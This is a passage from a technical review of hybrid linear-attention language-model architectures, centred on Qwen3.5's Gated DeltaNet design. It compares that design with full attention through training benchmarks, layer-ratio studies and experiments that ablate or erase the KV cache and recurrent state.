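The first comparison came with the layer itself. In 2024, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. Three of the models had only recurrent layers and differed in the update rule: DeltaNet (correction only), Mamba2 (decay only) and Gated DeltaNet (both). The researchers hid one item in filler text and asked each model to return it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

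| Hidden item and filler | Tokens | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive text | 2,000 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
| Passkey in repetitive text | 8,000 | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays | 4,000 | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Random identifier in essays | 2,000 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| Random identifier in essays | 4,000 | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Repetitive filler contains little worth storing, so the model only has to retain the passkey. DeltaNet did this almost perfectly, while Mamba2 had lost most passkeys by 8,000 tokens. Essays keep adding new content, and DeltaNet cannot clear its state quickly, so it returned fewer than a fifth of the numbers at 4,000 tokens. Gated DeltaNet was the best of the three on essays, but its decay lowered its score on the repetitive text by a few points.

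Even Gated DeltaNet returned only 29.6 percent of the numbers at 8,000 tokens. These were small models tested beyond their training length, so the length at which they failed doesn't apply to Qwen3.5. But full-attention layers are meant to prevent this kind of failure.

The same paper shows how general language tests can miss this weakness. The pure Gated DeltaNet model predicted Wikipedia text better than a Transformer trained on the same data, with a perplexity of 16.42 against 18.53. But on six sets of questions about real documents, it averaged 30.6 against the Transformer's 37.0. The gap was widest on a set that tests finding facts in long official documents, at 23.7 against 52.2.

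Two hybrids did better than either, with averages of 39.0 and 40.1. One combined Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention, in which each token is compared only with the most recent ones, and the other also had Mamba2 layers. Neither used full attention, but the window covered 2,000 tokens and the researchers had cut the test documents to that length, so the attention layers had access to the whole document, as they would with full attention. The result supports mixing the two kinds of layer, but it doesn't show whether the hybrids can recall a fact that has left the window.

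### Qwen's comparison at 25 billion parameters

In August 2026, Qwen published its own comparison of three models in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. It is the closest available test of Qwen3.5's design, because all three models follow the Qwen3.5 architecture apart from their attention. Each has 28 layers and 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. One model uses full attention in every layer. The other two use it in every fourth layer. Of these, one uses Gated DeltaNet in the remaining 21 layers, and the other uses sliding-window attention with a window of only 128 tokens. The team trained each model on 400 billion tokens in sequences of 4,000 tokens, then on 80 billion in sequences of 32,000.

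| Benchmark | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid | Gated DeltaNet hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.65 | 66.30 | 66.26 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version) | 37.59 | 40.67 | 42.82 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 21.76 | 22.45 | 23.45 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 49.40 | 45.48 | 53.98 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.13 | 74.22 | 77.07 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 63.78 | 65.88 | 68.72 |
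| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 47.74 | 51.33 | 54.83 |
| EvalPlus (short Python programs) | 51.01 | 52.12 | 49.71 |
| MultiPL-E (eight programming languages) | 39.73 | 41.93 | 47.48 |
| **Average** | **49.87** | **51.15** | **53.81** |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat full attention on eight of the nine benchmarks and averaged 3.9 points higher. It also beat the sliding-window hybrid on seven. The two hybrids differed most on MATH, where the sliding-window hybrid scored 3.9 points below full attention and the Gated DeltaNet hybrid scored 4.6 points above it.

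The exception is EvalPlus, on which the Gated DeltaNet hybrid came last, 1.3 points behind full attention. This probably doesn't reflect a real weakness in programming, since the hybrid gained 7.8 points on the other programming benchmark. EvalPlus is also a small test. One of its two problem sets, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so chance alone typically moves a score near 50 percent on that set by about 4 points.

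Qwen trained each design once, but another experiment in the paper gives some idea of how much such scores vary. Nine models that differed only in where they placed an extra lookup table had final losses between 1.540 and 1.544. Their averages on the same nine benchmarks ranged from 46.6 to 47.9, and their EvalPlus scores from 50.2 to 53.1. Given that spread, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's deficit on EvalPlus and the sliding-window hybrid's overall lead of 1.3 points could both be chance. The Gated DeltaNet hybrid's 3.9-point lead is too large to dismiss as chance.

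The hybrid's lead could still come partly from the training settings. When Qwen raised the learning rate by a factor of 2.6 and doubled the batch size for a larger model with 156 billion parameters, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 56.4 to 60.6, slightly more than the difference between the attention designs. The paper says the best settings depend on the architecture, but it doesn't report whether the team tuned them separately for the three attention designs. If all three designs shared settings that suited the hybrid better, those settings inflated its lead.

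The paper also cautions that the comparison doesn't isolate which component causes the improvement. A Gated DeltaNet layer has a short convolution and its own gates in addition to the recurrence. In Qwen3.5 itself, the layer has 12 percent more parameters than a full-attention layer. It would have been useful to include a fourth model that adds a convolution to full attention.

The more serious omission is a test of long texts, which the model is marketed as handling well. All nine benchmarks use fairly short prompts. The three models had trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens, so Qwen could have compared how well they retrieve facts at that length, but the paper gives no such scores. It describes periodic full attention as "particularly important for long-context performance" without publishing the comparison behind that claim.

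All the scores were also measured before post-training. The same paper describes a shortcut in another part of the network that hardly changed pretraining loss or benchmark scores but clearly harmed the model after post-training. An attention design could likewise cause harm that appears only after post-training.

### A second comparison, with a different result

Moonshot AI had run a similar experiment a year earlier. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the variant of Gated DeltaNet with a separate decay factor for each component of the key. The paper compared a KDA hybrid with a Gated DeltaNet hybrid and a full-attention model. Each had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and was trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The full-attention layers used multi-head latent attention, a form of softmax attention that stores keys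 and values in compressed form.

Six of the benchmarks also appear in Qwen's comparison. The table shows how many points the Gated DeltaNet hybrid gained or lost relative to full attention in each:

| Benchmark | Qwen, 25 billion parameters | Moonshot, 48 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +3.6 | +0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | +5.2 | +0.7 |
| BBH | +4.9 | −1.0 |
| GSM8K | +1.9 | −2.0 |
| MATH | +4.6 | −0.6 |
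| EvalPlus | −1.3 | +3.6 |
| Mean | +3.2 | +0.2 |

The reversal on EvalPlus is further evidence that programming isn't a particular weakness of the hybrid. But the hybrid's large advantage in Qwen's experiment almost disappeared in Moonshot's. Moonshot trained its models on about three times as many tokens, which might explain the difference if the hybrid's lead shrinks with longer training. Moonshot's full-attention baseline also used a different attention mechanism, which may have been stronger than Qwen's. The published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations.

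Moonshot also tested the models after fine-tuning on instructions and at a context length of 128,000 tokens. Averaging the scores in *Kimi Linear* gives:

| Tests | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 benchmarks after pretraining | 68.1 | 68.6 | 69.7 |
| 12 benchmarks after fine-tuning | 52.8 | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| 8 long-context tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid and full attention perform about equally well on short texts. The hybrid's 3.6-point lead on EvalPlus had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning, when full attention led by 0.1 points. Neither company's results suggest that replacing three quarters of the full-attention layers harms performance on short texts. Qwen's figures suggest that it improves performance, but this is less certain.

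The long-context row is more worrying for Qwen3.5's design. This is the only comparison here of a sizeable Gated DeltaNet hybrid with its full-attention counterpart at such a length, and the hybrid came out a point behind. The individual tests were:

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER (artificial retrieval and tracking) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
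| MRCR (choosing among similar passages) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| HELMET-ICL (learning from examples in the prompt) | 88.0 | 85.5 | 90.0 |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long documents) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Frames (combining facts from several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| RepoQA (finding a function in a code base) | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| Long Code Arena, library-based code | 32.8 | 34.7 | 37.1 |
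| Long Code Arena, commit messages | 33.2 | 30.5 | 32.7 |

The Gated DeltaNet hybrid lost most on LongBench v2, where models answer questions that require reasoning about long documents. Its deficit of 3.5 points amounts to about 18 of the benchmark's 503 questions. On RULER and MRCR, the two artificial tests that depend most on retrieval, it lost 0.8 points and gained 1.3, respectively. A limited memory would suggest a different pattern, with the largest losses on retrieval. With one training run per design, a one-point difference in the average score is weak evidence of harm. It is also somewhat reassuring, because a hybrid that couldn't use distant text would have fallen much further behind.

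### The update rule and the gate

The KDA hybrid beat the Gated DeltaNet hybrid in all three groups of tests, and by 3.3 points on long texts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a later paper from a separate group, reports the same ordering in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA lowered loss by about 0.02 and raised scores by 2 to 6 points in mathematics and 5 points on MMLU-Pro. That drop in loss reduces perplexity by about 2 percent, which is substantial for a change to the decay gate alone. The single decay factor in each head of Qwen3.5 is therefore probably not the best available choice, though it was the established one when Alibaba designed Qwen3-Next.

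KDA's advantage on long texts depended on position encoding. Moonshot's main model has no rotary encoding in its full-attention layers. Adding it lowered the KDA hybrid's long-context average from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below that of full attention. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding makes the full-attention layers rely too much on short-range order, so the model adapts less well to long texts. Qwen3.5 keeps rotary encoding, but only on a quarter of each head's components, a setting that Moonshot did not report testing.

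A smaller experiment in *Kimi Linear* bears directly on the released Qwen3.5. Using a KDA hybrid with 16 layers, Moonshot changed one component of the linear-attention layers at a time:

| Variant | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| KDA hybrid, sigmoid gate on the output | 5.65 |
| No gate on the output | 5.67 |
| SiLU gate on the output | 5.81 |
| No short convolution | 5.70 |
| Full attention in every layer | 5.77 |

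The SiLU gate, which Qwen3.5 uses, was worse than no gate and eliminated the hybrid's advantage over full attention. This was one small model with a slightly different recurrence, so the penalty may be smaller in Qwen3.5, but Qwen's later switch to the sigmoid also suggests that SiLU is the worse choice. The switch makes it unclear which gate Qwen used in its 25-billion comparison, because the paper describes the test models as following the Qwen3.5 architecture but presents the sigmoid as the gate that the team now uses. If the test hybrid had the sigmoid, its scores somewhat overstate how well Qwen3.5's released architecture performs.

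The hybrid beat full attention by 0.12 in this test, and the convolution accounts for 0.05 of that. So some of the gain that comparisons attribute to linear attention may come from the convolution, which takes little compute and which designers could also add to a full-attention layer.

A wider survey of update rules suggests that a hybrid needs some controlled way of forgetting, but not necessarily the delta rule. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with six kinds of linear attention, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion. Gated DeltaNet was the best linear layer when used alone. In hybrids, HGRN-2, which has a learned decay but no delta rule, did equally well in the larger models and better in the smaller ones. At their best ratios of linear to full-attention layers, both hybrids beat a full-attention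 Transformer at recall by 2 to 5 points. RetNet, whose decay rate is fixed regardless of the text, had almost no recall even with full-attention layers added. Wang and colleagues conclude that how well a linear layer works alone is a poor guide to how well it works in a hybrid. Full-attention layers can evidently make up for some of the linear layers' weaknesses, but not all of them.

### How many full-attention layers?

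Wang and colleagues also varied the ratio of linear to full-attention layers. For each kind of linear attention, they trained hybrids at 24:1, 12:1, 6:1 and 3:1, as well as a model with no full attention. The average score on six language tests hardly changed, staying mostly between 0.55 and 0.57 in the 1.3-billion-parameter models. But recall, as measured by RULER, nearly doubled from 24:1 to 3:1. The purely linear models scored between about 0.10 and 0.35 on recall, and the full-attention Transformer about 0.42. At 3:1, most kinds of hybrid came close to the Transformer or passed it, and Gated DeltaNet reached its highest recall. The paper recommends a ratio between 3:1 and 6:1.

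This is the best public evidence for choosing the ratio by recall, but Wang and colleagues tested no mixture with more full attention than 3:1, so they could not see whether recall would have kept rising at 2:1 or 1:1. Their models also had a context of only 4,096 tokens. A layer's fixed-size state has to summarise 64 times as much text at Qwen3.5's native limit, which might call for more full attention.

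Moonshot covered the other side of 3:1 but judged the ratio by perplexity. It trained the 16-layer model with five mixtures, using the same amount of computation for each:

| KDA layers per full-attention layer | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 9.45 | 5.77 |
| 1 | 9.29 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 9.23 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 9.23 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 9.34 | 5.82 |

The validation text differed markedly from the training text, which makes it the harder test. Perplexity was lowest at a ratio of 3:1, but it was only 0.2 percent higher at 1:1 and 0.9 percent higher at 7:1. It was 2.1 percent higher with full attention alone, and higher still at 15:1.

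Published estimates of chance variation differ too much to show how many of these gaps are real. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) reports a perplexity of 18.88 ± 0.27 across three runs of one KDA hybrid with different random seeds, a spread of about 1.4 percent. Qwen estimates the noise in its large runs at less than 0.001 in training loss, or 0.1 percent in perplexity. All the ratios from 1:1 to 7:1 are indistinguishable if the noise is 1.4 percent, but if it is below 0.1 percent, 7:1 is clearly worse than 3:1 and 1:1 is still very close to 3:1. Training each pair of designs from the same seeds, as *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) does with tiny models, would help separate real differences from chance.

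The experiments support 3:1 as a good choice but don't show that it is the optimum. Perplexity is nearly flat around that ratio, and recall in small models already matches full attention there. Memory use is a reason not to add more full attention, since at 1:1 Qwen3.5 would have 30 full-attention layers instead of 15 and a KV cache twice as large, with no measured improvement. A ratio of 6:1 or 7:1 would roughly halve the cache, and the evidence against it is weaker than the popularity of 3:1 might suggest. Qwen has published no scores for other ratios. *Systolic Linear Attention* used 4:1 in its main comparison and also found a lower perplexity than with full attention, 18.57 against 19.58.

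### Sparse attention in the remaining layers

A newer alternative keeps the 3:1 layout but reduces the computation in every fourth layer. Qwen replaced full attention with Qwen Sparse Attention late in the training of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters. For each token, a small added network called an indexer scores the earlier text in blocks of four tokens. The layer then applies softmax attention only to the 512 highest-scoring blocks, plus any tokens that don't yet fill a block. It therefore attends to about 2,048 tokens, which is less than 1 percent of a 262,144-token text.

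The team first trained the indexer on about 2 billion tokens to imitate the weights that full attention produced. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 200 billion. The second stage was necessary, because switching to sparse attention without it caused a clear drop in performance. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares the result with a version that kept full attention:

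| Test | Full attention in every fourth layer | Sparse attention in every fourth layer |
|---|---|---|
| Eight general benchmarks, average | 75.9 | 76.8 |
| RULER, 128,000–256,000 tokens | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| RULER, 512,000–1 million tokens | 90.1 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | 94.2 | 93.0 |
| MRCR, 512,000 tokens | 30.7 | 40.5 |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | 20.7 | 26.4 |

Sparse and full attention perform nearly equally up to 256,000 tokens. Beyond that, sparse attention is better, perhaps because full attention gives a little weight to each of several hundred thousand irrelevant tokens, which together outweigh the relevant ones. The experiment suggests that the fourth layers contribute by attending to a small number of well-chosen tokens. In Qwen3.5 these layers still attend to every token, so much of the model's remaining computation on long texts was probably avoidable. The experiment doesn't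 show that the model could work without those layers, because the indexer still searches the whole text.

### From 48 billion parameters to 397 billion

Qwen3.5 has about eight times as many parameters as Moonshot's test models and nearly six times as many active ones. Moonshot's scaling experiment gives a rough idea of how the comparison might change with size. It trained full-attention models and KDA hybrids in five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve to each set of losses. According to *Kimi Linear*, the curves are

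full attention: loss = 2.3092 × C^(−0.0536)

KDA hybrid: loss = 2.2879 × C^(−0.0527)

where C is the training computation in petaflop/s-days, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day. Moonshot summarises the difference as a 1.16-fold gain in efficiency, so full attention needs about 16 percent more computation to reach the same loss. This was a demanding test for the hybrid. The team tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid without adjustment.

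The full-attention curve is slightly steeper, though, so the fitted curves imply that the hybrid's advantage shrinks as models grow. It would fall from 15 percent at 10 petaflop/s-days to 6 percent at 1,000. Fits to five small models aren't precise enough for this extrapolation, and slightly different exponents could make the advantage grow instead. These results therefore don't justify assuming that a lead measured in small models will persist at the size of Qwen3.5.

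There is even less evidence on reinforcement learning, which Alibaba credits with much of Qwen3.5's improvement. Moonshot trained its KDA hybrid and its full-attention model on the same mathematics problems with identical settings. The hybrid improved faster on both the training problems and two separate tests. Moonshot did not report the same experiment for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

No one has published a comparison of the hybrid with full attention at 397 billion parameters, which would require training a second model of that size. Alibaba promised a technical report on Qwen3.5 in February 2026, but in August Qwen's researchers were still citing the February blog post as the source for the model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers a separate model in the series.

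## Experiments that disable or edit layers in trained hybrids

Training comparisons measure how well a hybrid works as a whole. To find out what each kind of layer contributes, researchers disable or alter one kind in a trained model and see which tasks fail. Experiments on Qwen3.5 and its relatives largely confirm that the full-attention layers perform exact lookup. The linear-attention layers act as memory that uses little compute, but they also help form the query for the lookup and carry instructions about how to answer.

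### Skipping whole layers

The crudest edit skips a layer, so that each token's vector passes through unchanged. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this to Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers. Their test on Wikipedia text is the original source of the figure that removing the linear-attention layers multiplies perplexity by more than 35,000, against about 82 for the full-attention layers:

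| Layers removed | Perplexity | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 1 |
| All 18 Gated DeltaNet layers | 268,337 | 35,200 |
| All 6 full-attention layers | 625 | 82 |
| 18 random layers (mean of five trials) | 1,748,920 | 229,000 |
| 6 random layers, including the first (one trial) | 204,370 | 26,800 |
| 6 random layers, without the first (mean of four trials) | 350 | 46 |

The 400-fold difference in perplexity overstates the importance of linear attention, because removing it takes out three times as many layers and perplexity grows exponentially with the training loss. The loss rises by 10.5 without the 18 linear-attention layers, or 0.58 per layer, and by 4.4 without the 6 full-attention layers, or 0.73 per layer. By this rough measure, each full-attention layer matters slightly more.

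A perplexity of 268,337 means that the model no longer works at all, because giving every token in Qwen3.5's vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of about 250,000. The remaining layers receive vectors unlike any in training and pass even stranger ones to the layers above. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, point out that every activation after the first edit is imperfect and that further edits probably compound the error.

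Skipping a layer also removes its feed-forward network. The first layer has an outsized effect. Of five trials that each removed six random layers, the one that included the first layer did far more damage than the others. The other four did less damage than removing the six full-attention layers. The edit that removes all linear attention always includes the first layer.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment that edited only the first three layers of Qwen3.5-9B, all of which are Gated DeltaNet layers. Removing them completely raised perplexity from 10.6 to about 60,000. Disabling only their linear attention and keeping their feed-forward networks raised it to 1,059. Replacing all three layers with a fitted linear map that processes each token separately raised it to 44.7. The map has no access to earlier tokens, so losing the layers' memory of the text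 accounts for only a small part of the damage.

Removing either kind of layer from Qwen3.5-0.8B also had similar effects on benchmark scores, reducing MMLU to about the level of guessing and GSM8K to zero. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 20.2 percent without linear attention and 21.0 percent without full attention. Removing equal numbers of randomly chosen layers gave almost the same averages.

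Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer comparison. Each of its 36 blocks runs attention and a Mamba2 recurrence in parallel, so Borobia and colleagues could disable either one while keeping the other and the feed-forward network. Perplexity rose 53-fold without the recurrence and 3.2-fold without attention. This supports the weaker claim that predicting ordinary text depends more on the recurrence than on attention, at least in a small model with short prompts. Borobia and colleagues caution that the ratios may not hold in larger models.

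### Erasing one memory and keeping the other

A less disruptive edit keeps every layer and changes only the layers' stored state. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues let a model read a context normally, then erased either its KV cache or its recurrent states (including the short convolution's buffer) before giving it a question. All layers then processed the question normally.

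The table gives scores in percent for Qwen3.5-4B, 9B and 27B, in that order:

| Task | Nothing erased | Only KV cache kept | Only recurrent state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a value in a small dictionary | 100 / 100 / 100 | 89 / 94 / 99 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Name the item at a given place in a list | 100 / 100 / 100 | 98 / 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Answer in a language requested earlier | 97 / 96 / 99 | 1 / 1 / 8 | 70 / 62 / 83 |
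| Keep up a persona described earlier | 69 / 74 / 74 | 14 / 8 / 31 | 49 / 63 / 66 |

Exact lookup depended entirely on the KV cache. Limited capacity can't explain the zero scores, because the dictionaries had only 15 to 30 entries and the lists only 4 to 10. The gated delta rule can also support some retrieval, since small models built only from Gated DeltaNet layers manage it. Hybrids apparently learn during training to rely on full attention for exact lookup.

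With only the KV cache, Qwen3.5-9B could usually name the requested language when asked, but it needed the recurrent state to answer in that language. In 60 trials with only the KV cache, it gave the language's English name 90 percent of the time and its name in the requested language 5 percent of the time. With only the recurrent state, it gave the English name 10 percent of the time and the name in the requested language 95 percent of the time.

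An empty memory is an unusual input, so the edit itself could have caused some of these failures. The researchers therefore also combined the KV cache from one prompt with the recurrent state from another, where each prompt had its own dictionary and language instruction. The 4B and 9B models always took the value from the prompt that supplied the KV cache and the language from the prompt that supplied the recurrent state. The 27B model did so about 95 percent of the time. This is stronger evidence because both memories came from ordinary text.

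A software fault can also produce false zeros by making a layer appear to remember nothing. Afendulev and colleagues found that most public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If the question arrives as a block of tokens, the program silently starts from an empty state. They checked for this fault by confirming that the restored state changed the model's output.

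### Longer texts and harder tasks

Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, is the closest relative of the large Qwen3.5 in which researchers have erased the recurrent state or the KV cache. In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested it on the simple task of finding one item in filler text. It scored 100 percent with both memories intact, 99 percent without the recurrent state and 0 without the KV cache. They warn that this result doesn't mean the recurrent state is redundant in general.

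Harder tasks justify the warning. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Replay*, kept the KV cache and erased the recurrent state in Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B. These are scores on four RULER tasks at 16,000 tokens:

| Task | Model | Nothing erased | State erased | State rebuilt from last 5% of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find hidden items | 4B | 100 | 79 | 100 |
| | 27B | 100 | 88 | 100 |
| Follow chains of variables | 4B | 100 | 24 | 100 |
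| | 27B | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Find the most common words | 4B | 99 | 22 | 99 |
| | 27B | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Answer questions on documents | 4B | 83 | 33 | 84 |
| | 27B | 88 | 38 | 88 |

The model mostly kept its ability to find hidden items, but its performance collapsed on tasks that combine information from many places. So the model can need its recurrent state even for facts that remain in the KV cache.

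Rebuilding the state from the last 5 percent of the text, about 800 tokens, restored nearly everything, so for these tasks the recurrent state doesn't have to preserve much of the distant text directly. But the saved full-attention outputs that Liu and colleagues fed to the linear-attention layers already contained information from the whole text. Giving the model only the last 800 tokens would be a much harsher test. The benchmarks also didn't test whether a language or persona instruction at the start of a long text would survive the rebuilding, which seems the greatest risk given the previous experiment.

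Yu and colleagues edited Qwen3-Next more selectively. They estimated from the model's weights how quickly each head's state decays, then erased the states of heads in which old content should shrink to a thousandth of its original size within 1,024 tokens. Average scores over 13 RULER tasks stayed within one point of the original model's, but the score on one task with many competing keys fell from 100 to 87 percent at 16,000 tokens.

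The two memories also interact, which makes it hard to isolate either with an edit. The KV cache in these experiments comes from a prefill in which the linear-attention layers worked normally, so its keys and values already include those layers' contributions. Errors can spread in a similar way. In *Beyond K/V Caches*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erased only Qwen3.5-9B's short-convolution buffers, which hold the last few tokens. New tokens soon overwrote the buffers, but the error had already entered the recurrent state and continued to affect the output. Restoring the state after four tokens reduced the KL divergence from normal output to 0.007 at the eighth token, while restoring the buffers instead left it at 0.070.

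The same researchers converted the KV cache and recurrent state of Qwen3.5-4B into a form that the 27B model could use. With both converted, the output's divergence from normal was 0.593. Replacing the converted KV cache with the 27B model's own reduced the divergence to 0.335, replacing the recurrent state instead reduced it to 0.101, and replacing both reduced it to 0.017. The recurrent state appears more important here, but the conversion may have damaged it more. In a separate test, one converted state was numerically much closer to the correct state than another but produced a slightly worse continuation, so the size of an error in the state is a poor guide to its effect.

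### Linear attention builds the query

In 2025, Michalak and Abreu switched off attention heads in Jamba and two sizes of RecurrentGemma, which are hybrids that use recurrent layers other than Gated DeltaNet. The models failed every retrieval test without attention, but 15 percent of the heads were enough for nearly perfect retrieval. Michalak and Abreu concluded that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval.

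*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports a similar concentration in a hybrid made from a small Llama model. Removing heads one at a time showed that 11 of 20 attention heads were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of 492 recurrent heads. The researchers had kept those 20 attention heads because they mattered for retrieval in the original model, which partly explains the difference.

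These experiments show where the lookup happens. They don't show how the model determines what to look up. Zeng and colleagues investigated this with prompts that contain eight key-value pairs, such as mango=wood, and a question about one key. They worked mainly on Qwen3.5-9B and proceeded in four steps:

1. They cut the model off after successive layers. Retrieval stayed at chance until they included the fifth full-attention layer, where it jumped to 67 percent of the full model's level above chance.
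2. They took two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, and copied the output of the three linear-attention layers just before that full-attention layer from one prompt to the other. They did this only at the last token. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99 percent of cases. Copying from any other block of linear-attention layers had no effect.
3. They recomputed the attention scores with either the query or the keys from a run without those three layers. The preference for the correct entry fell from 5.45 to 1.36 with the altered query, but only to 4.80 with the altered keys.
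4. They copied only the three layers' recurrent states just before the last token. This also redirected 99 percent of answers, whereas copying the block's input at the last token redirected none.

So the recurrent state stores which key the question is about, and the linear-attention layers use that information to build the query. Full attention then finds the matching value. This is consistent with the erasure experiments, where the question came after the erasure, so the linear-attention layers could still process it normally.

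With the three layers removed, the model still answered every question correctly because later full-attention layers compensated. But the attention that the first lookup layer gave to the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. A test that removes layers and checks only the answers can identify components the model needs, but it can miss those that have a backup, as it would have here.

The first block serves a different function. Without it, accuracy fell to 1 percent, but the token-by-token linear map restored accuracy to 100 percent. For this task, the block only has to put each token's identity into a form that later layers can use, so it isn't acting as memory in any useful sense.

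The query-building role also appears in hybrids that don't use Gated DeltaNet. IBM's Granite-4.0-H family uses Mamba2. When Zeng and colleagues removed both query-building blocks from its 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to zero. Inserting the query-building block from Qwen3.5-9B, with linear maps to translate between the models' vectors, raised accuracy to 94 percent without changing either model's weights. With a linear map alone, accuracy reached only 14 percent.

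### Predicting which cached tokens matter

If linear attention helps direct the lookup, its behaviour while the model reads a document might indicate which tokens the model will look up later. Li, Lou and Li (2026) tested this in *GateSight* on Qwen3.8-27B, which has the same numbers of Gated DeltaNet and full-attention layers as Qwen3.5-27B. They had the model write four continuations of each document and calculated how much removing each KV-cache entry would change the attention output. They then compared this measure of usefulness with the write strength, decay and value size in the preceding Gated DeltaNet layers.

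The heads differ widely in how long they retain content. The median half-life was about 24 tokens, but 293 of the 2,304 heads kept half their content for at least 1,000 tokens. Strong writes in these slow heads only weakly predicted later usefulness, with a rank correlation of 0.23, compared with 0.10 for strong writes across all heads. Choosing entries by slow-head writes found 18 percent of the most useful tenth of entries, compared with 19 percent for choosing the oldest entries and an expected 10 percent for choosing at random.

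Combining many heads worked much better. Small neural networks that read the signals from up to six preceding layers, along with each token's age, found 41 percent of the most useful entries. The researchers used these predictions to discard parts of the KV cache before the model received any question. KVzip, the strongest rival at moderate compression, instead makes the model process the text a second time to see which entries it needs. RULER here uses texts of 4,096 tokens, and SCBench asks several questions about each long text:

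| Share of KV cache kept | SCBench: GateSight | SCBench: KVzip | RULER: GateSight | RULER: KVzip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| 40% | 51.7 | 60.4 | 91.9 | 95.5 |
| 10% | 37.4 | 27.9 | 76.6 | 29.4 |

GateSight was much better than KVzip when only 10 percent of the cache remained, but KVzip was better at 40 percent, mainly on tasks that require copying text exactly. GateSight took 0.25 seconds to score a text of 256,000 tokens, while KVzip took 100 seconds. On the sparse-attention model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a third method, KeyDiff, beat GateSight on RULER when half the cache or less remained.

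Some of GateSight's accuracy comes from the full-attention layers, because it gives more cache to layers whose output gates are more open on average. On three SCBench tasks with 40 percent of the cache, this raised the score from 48.4, when every layer got an equal share, to 57.6. The recurrent layers contain useful information about future lookups, but the correlations don't show that full attention relies on it. Li and colleagues didn't test Qwen3.5, and their estimator would need retraining for that model's weights.

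### Do the results carry over to 397 billion parameters?

None of these studies edits the attention layers of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. The safest result to apply to that model is that exact lookup needs the KV cache. Afendulev and colleagues found this in nine hybrids from five families, which never scored above 2 percent on either retrieval task with the recurrent state alone. The much larger Qwen3-Next also failed without its KV cache.

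The recurrent state's influence on language probably carries over too, though perhaps less completely. Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction 41 percent of the time with only the recurrent state and 25 percent with only the KV cache. For personas, the KV cache was more useful. The separation was cleaner in Qwen3.5-27B, but there too the KV cache alone preserved more of the persona than in the smaller Qwen models.

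Afendulev and colleagues gave models lists of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then asked whether "sleep", which was not on the list, had appeared. With only the recurrent state, the 4B and 9B models wrongly said yes almost 90 percent of the time, but they rarely did so for unrelated words. With only the KV cache, they almost never made this mistake. This suggests that the state stores the gist of a list and the cache stores its exact words. But the difference disappeared in the 27B model, which had an error rate of 29 percent with either memory.

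The location of query building also changes with size. Zeng and colleagues removed or transplanted all the blocks they had identified in each of six Qwen3.5 models:

| Model | Query-building blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 34% | 75% |

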